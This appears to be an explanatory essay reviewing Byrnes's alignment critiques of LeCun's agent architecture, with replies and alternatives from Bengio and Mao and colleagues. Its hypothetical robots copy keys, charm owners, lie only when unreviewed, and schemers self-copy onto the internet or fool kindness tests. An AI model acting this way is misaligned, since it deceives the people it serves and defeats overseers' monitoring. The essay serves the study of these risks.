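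The comparison with aviation is persuasive for faults that show up early and do limited damage. Engineers made jets safe because they could examine each crash, ground the other planes and fix the fault. The comparison fails if an agent has a reason to hide its faults during testing, because engineers would then have no failure to examine. LeCun's account of the 2026 incidents also helps his critics, because agents that did exactly what they were asked still harmed a company that had no part in the task. Better sandboxes would have contained these agents, but the agents would still have lacked the empathy that he wants to hardwire.

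### Hunger, pain and curiosity as reasons to take control

The most detailed critique of the social drives is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable machines, but only if someone works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost module.

His first argument concerns the drives unrelated to people. An agent with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and stop others from changing that goal. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

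Suppose the delivery robot has a hunger drive that adds a cost of 1 for every hour its battery is flat. Its owner nearly always plugs it in, but there is a 5% chance that she will go away for 100 hours and forget, so the expected cost is 5. If the robot can copy the key to the charging room for a cost of 2, it will. If charming her into leaving the door unlocked has a cost of only 1, it will do that instead. The hunger drive isn't defined in terms of keys or influence over people, but both reduce the robot's expected cost. Pain has a similar effect if people might hurt the robot, and so does curiosity if they might leave it with nothing new to explore.

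Deleting these three drives would not remove the problem. Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to secure its own power and equipment, and a robot that wanted only to deliver parcels would still need a charged battery. Giving that robot a hunger drive makes a charged battery an end in itself, when its owner wants the battery charged only so that the robot can make deliveries. Marklund and colleagues analyse this error of treating a means as an end.

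People could also treat the robot well. This lowers its expected cost of depending on them, but it would still copy the key whenever the remaining risk had a higher expected cost than copying. Byrnes adds that human employees who respond well to good treatment also have innate motives for friendship and fairness. Sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, but treating them kindly does not reliably make them kind.

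The argument shows that the robot has an incentive, not that the robot will act on it. A robot that plans three steps ahead and has no concept of a key will not copy one. But LeCun wants agents that plan over long periods, which could find such plans. His remark about dominance does not answer the argument, because the robot in the example has no wish to dominate anyone. His design relies on the social drives to outweigh the incentive.

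### A frozen score for happiness

LeCun does not explain how to compute the social drives, so Byrnes offers what he says is a guess at the method. In his version, the designers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

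The table uses a simple total, in which the first four ratings count in favour and pain counts against.

| Scene | Interaction | Company | Joy | Praise | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot helps a family move house | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| The robot keeps people strapped to beds on heroin drips, and they thank it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 39 |

In the second scene, which is Byrnes's example, the designers asked the wrong questions. The network's answers are correct, because the people really are euphoric and grateful.

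In another of his examples, the network does make a mistake. The robot notices that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts to make its own. While adjusting the picture, it finds a texture that produces an absurdly low cost and plays a film of that texture in a loop. If people might switch the film off, the robot has a reason to stop them.

The frozen score must generalise correctly to scenes unlike the labelled frames, and the critic must do the same for plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes errors in both more harmful because a search over many options tends to find the ones that look better than they are, as with the warehouse robot choosing among ten aisles.

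Byrnes uses the heroin drip as one example from a practically endless number of cases in which the score would reward something its designers would hate. He does not predict this outcome in particular, since the critic might never learn to favour heroin drips, just as he himself does not seek out heroin.

### Replies to the critique

One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes in abstract states from the perception module and the world model, not video frames. The reader is right, and this weakens the film example, since a good world model would represent a film as a film. The drip example still holds, because an accurate representation would contain delighted people. Byrnes also points out that abstract states are harder to label. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, raters need to know which of the two the robot's internal state represents, but they cannot read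 that state. The states also change their meaning as perception learns, so the frozen score could fail in the same way as the pain function that took its input from a learned encoder.

Better questions would help with the drips. Another reader suggested scoring each outcome by how people today would judge it if they were fully informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agrees that changes like this would improve on LeCun's list. However, an AI can understand such a standard without pursuing it, and nobody has shown how to make an AI pursue it.

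Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of the critique, would add networks to the architecture that translate the world model's states into text people can check. He also treats "immutable" as a matter of degree. The intrinsic cost and the upper levels of the world model would both change very slowly and under supervision, so that the cost, the translators and people's understanding of the machine could keep up. He suggests that the upper levels should change little over any five-year period.

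This proposal addresses changing representations directly, but an agent that kept the same high-level concepts for five years would struggle to understand anything new in that time, and few companies would accept such a delay. The translators are also learned networks, so if the planner's score depended on their text, the planner could search for states that they describe in reassuring but false terms. They would be safer as a tool for human inspectors, with no influence on the score.

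Other readers point out that humans have innate drives and are often kind. Byrnes sees this as good reason to think a solution exists, and estimates that the human version of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what those lines are. The same drives might also fail to produce kindness in a machine that did not grow up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* expresses the same hope that the brain's largely hardwired "steering" system holds lessons for AI.

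Evolution found those lines by trial and error, and designers could also search for a reward, as Singh and colleagues did on their grids. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes replies that a search needs at least one good candidate among those it considers. Researchers could use trial and error to set the relative strength of several drives, but they would first need to know which drives to include.

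### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. They are the same function, because the penalty can only apply when something detects the lie.

Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores are behaviourist, and so are the reward models that developers train on examples of good and bad answers. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that such rewards teach a capable agent to conceal its misbehaviour.

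Suppose the delivery robot can tell customers that a late parcel is on schedule. Each lie avoids a complaint that would cost 3. A dispatcher reviews 80% of the conversations and adds a cost of 10 for every lie found.

| Conversations | Net cost of a lie |
|---|---|
| All, on average | 5 |
| Reviewed | 7 |
| Not reviewed | −3 |

As long as the critic cannot distinguish the two kinds of conversation, it predicts a cost of 5 for a lie, and the robot tells the truth. If the dispatcher reviews only daytime conversations, the critic can learn the difference, and the robot will lie at night. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 greatly increases the cost of daytime lies but leaves the last row unchanged.

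Byrnes expects the same process to lead powerful agents to *scheme*, that is, to act cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something much worse. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal the original had.

Byrnes answers several objections. One is that developers could set traps, offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and penalising it when it takes them. He compares this with punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner gets better at telling which chances are real, but he will still leave if the guards are gone and a bus is waiting outside. Another objection is that learning might favour "be honest" over "be honest unless nobody is checking" because the first rule is simpler. Byrnes replies that game-playing agents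 easily learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that this could stop small offences from growing into large ones, but he expects some offences to go undetected. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents less capable.

The prison analogy is circular because prisoners already want to leave before anyone punishes them. A robot that starts out honest has to try lying at night before its critic can learn that lies at night usually go unpunished. If reviewers catch nearly every early lie, the robot may never learn this from experience. The objection is weaker for a robot that plans, because it can work out the benefit of lying from its world model without trying it. The danger therefore depends on both how often people watch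 and how well the robot can predict when they will.

### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes thinks human social drives avoid this problem because they respond to what a person is thinking. *Reward Function Design* explains the mechanism using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a visible spider, but not for one that has just run behind the sofa. If fear depended on that detector alone, it would stop when a person closed their eyes. He proposes that the brain also has a learned predictor, which picks up signs of the spider in a person's thoughts and triggers real displeasure.

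Compassion would work similarly. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a predictor that recognises other people. The predictor also responds when someone thinks of a person far away, but it learns only when people are present, so thinking about absent friends does not train it to treat their suffering as harmless. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would know, because the thought of the aliens' deaths is itself unpleasant.

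For the delivery robot, such a cost would apply whenever its own world model represented a customer as deceived. If that cost were 10, a lie at night would have a net cost of 10 − 3 = 7, the same as in the daytime.

LeCun's intrinsic cost could work this way, since it scores the agent's own representation of present and future states. But his design lacks a reliable detector for deception or suffering in that representation. The brain's supposed solution suggests training the detector only where people can supply the right answer and freezing it everywhere else. The frozen detector would still have to stay accurate as the representations change and a planner searches for its errors.

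Reading the agent's thoughts is not enough by itself. A curiosity reward also depends on the agent's internal state, but Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. An agent can also lower a cost on its thoughts by keeping itself ignorant. A commenter on his 2023 critique says that Hitler, for example, arranged never to hear what was happening in the concentration camps. A robot with a cost on believing that it had hurt someone could avoid that cost by never checking whether it had.

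### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers copying two human drives into a powerful agent. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. On its own, it recreates the heroin-drip problem, because an agent that wants people to feel pleasure has a reason to put them in permanent bliss, whatever they would have chosen. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to think that others think well of oneself. In people, it develops into pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what others want, and Byrnes hopes it would restrain sympathy reward. He would leave out the drives' counterparts, which make it pleasant to see enemies suffer and to pick fights.

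He worries that the agent could draw the boundary of its concern in the wrong place. It might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also went back and forth for a long time on whether honesty would survive a huge imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, but a superintelligent agent could make getting caught practically impossible. Yet people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will report them if they fail. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in his opinion, stayed sane and humble. One ruler is little evidence, especially since Lee still depended on other people in ways that a superintelligent machine might not.

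Copying human drives may be unnecessary. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. This is a lower standard, but designers would need to know fairly well what those situations will be. The essay also acknowledges that an agent with long-term goals might still find a harmful way to reach them that its scruples do not rule out.

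### Language models and predictors without goals

Byrnes applies this argument only to systems that choose actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans, which include LeCun's design. By July 2026 he was calling this a terrifying way to build human-level AI, though not one certain to end in disaster. He excludes today's language models because he thinks they mostly choose their words by imitating human writing, so much of their good behaviour comes from the people they imitate. But he notes that training on problems with checkable answers has already led some models to lie and cheat, and he expects more such training to dilute the influence of imitation. The case for excluding language models therefore weakens as developers rely more on this training.

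Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system that has no goals. In 2025 he proposed *Scientist AI*, which would weigh explanations of the world and estimate the probability that a statement is true, without preferring one outcome to another. It would have no reason to protect a battery or keep a copied key. It could also check the plans of other agents. If it estimated a 3% chance that the delivery robot's route would injure someone and the limit was 1%, the robot would have to find another route.

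Such a predictor would still make errors, and a planner whose plans had to pass its check would tend to find those errors, as with the happiness score. Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action would bring about a result and then taking that action.

According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun regards language models as uncontrollable and wants explicit objectives so that people can control what a system does. Bengio, by contrast, sees an AI's own goals as the main way people could lose control. LeCun also said in Seoul that robots should be able to do things nobody trained them to do, by predicting what to do next. A system that only answers questions would need a planner to do this, and the planner would need a cost.

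### Raising the price of kindness

Designers need to know whether an agent helps people for those people's sake or for some other benefit. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose making help more costly and observing when the agent stops helping. Their example is a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. If the volunteer goes home once the date leaves, the motive is fairly clear. The researchers also require testing behaviour with no moral significance, because someone who ignores every cost may be inflexible rather than kind.

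The first test took place in a simulated orchard. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat any of it. A short agent can pick only from shrubs, fails 70% of the time and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent cannot see colours, so it has to notice which fruit the short agent is reaching for. It helps by picking that fruit and dropping it for the short agent to eat. To make helping harder, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, so the tall agent had to walk longer with nothing to eat.

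They gave the tall agent a built-in dislike of being better off:

reward = own reward − β × max(own running total − partner's running total, 0)

Older rewards fade from the running totals by 2.5% per step. If the totals are 10 and 2, the penalty is 6 per step with β = 0.75 and 2 with β = 0.25. The agents trained with deserts of up to 15 squares and were tested with deserts of up to 20. As the desert grew, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5, and the agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping altogether once the cost rose. Mao and colleagues did not run the second test, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' morality.

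The formula also has a loophole, because the tall agent can avoid the penalty by going hungry instead of helping. A fruit that gives a reward of 1 adds 1 to the agent's running total, then 0.975, then 0.951 and so on, for a sum of 40. If the agent stays ahead and we ignore discounting, eating that fruit adds 40β to its later penalties, which is 10 even for the agent with the weakest concern. A count of helpful acts would not show why the agent had stopped eating.

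A price test would also have trouble exposing the schemer that Byrnes describes. Suppose a robot gives up 20 units of task value to help a stranger because it expects its owner to reward it with unsupervised access to the warehouse, which it values at 50 units. It would still help if it had to give up 30 or 40 units, so it would look kinder than a robot that cared about the stranger but stopped at 25. To tell the two apart, the testers would have to know everything the first robot expected to gain.
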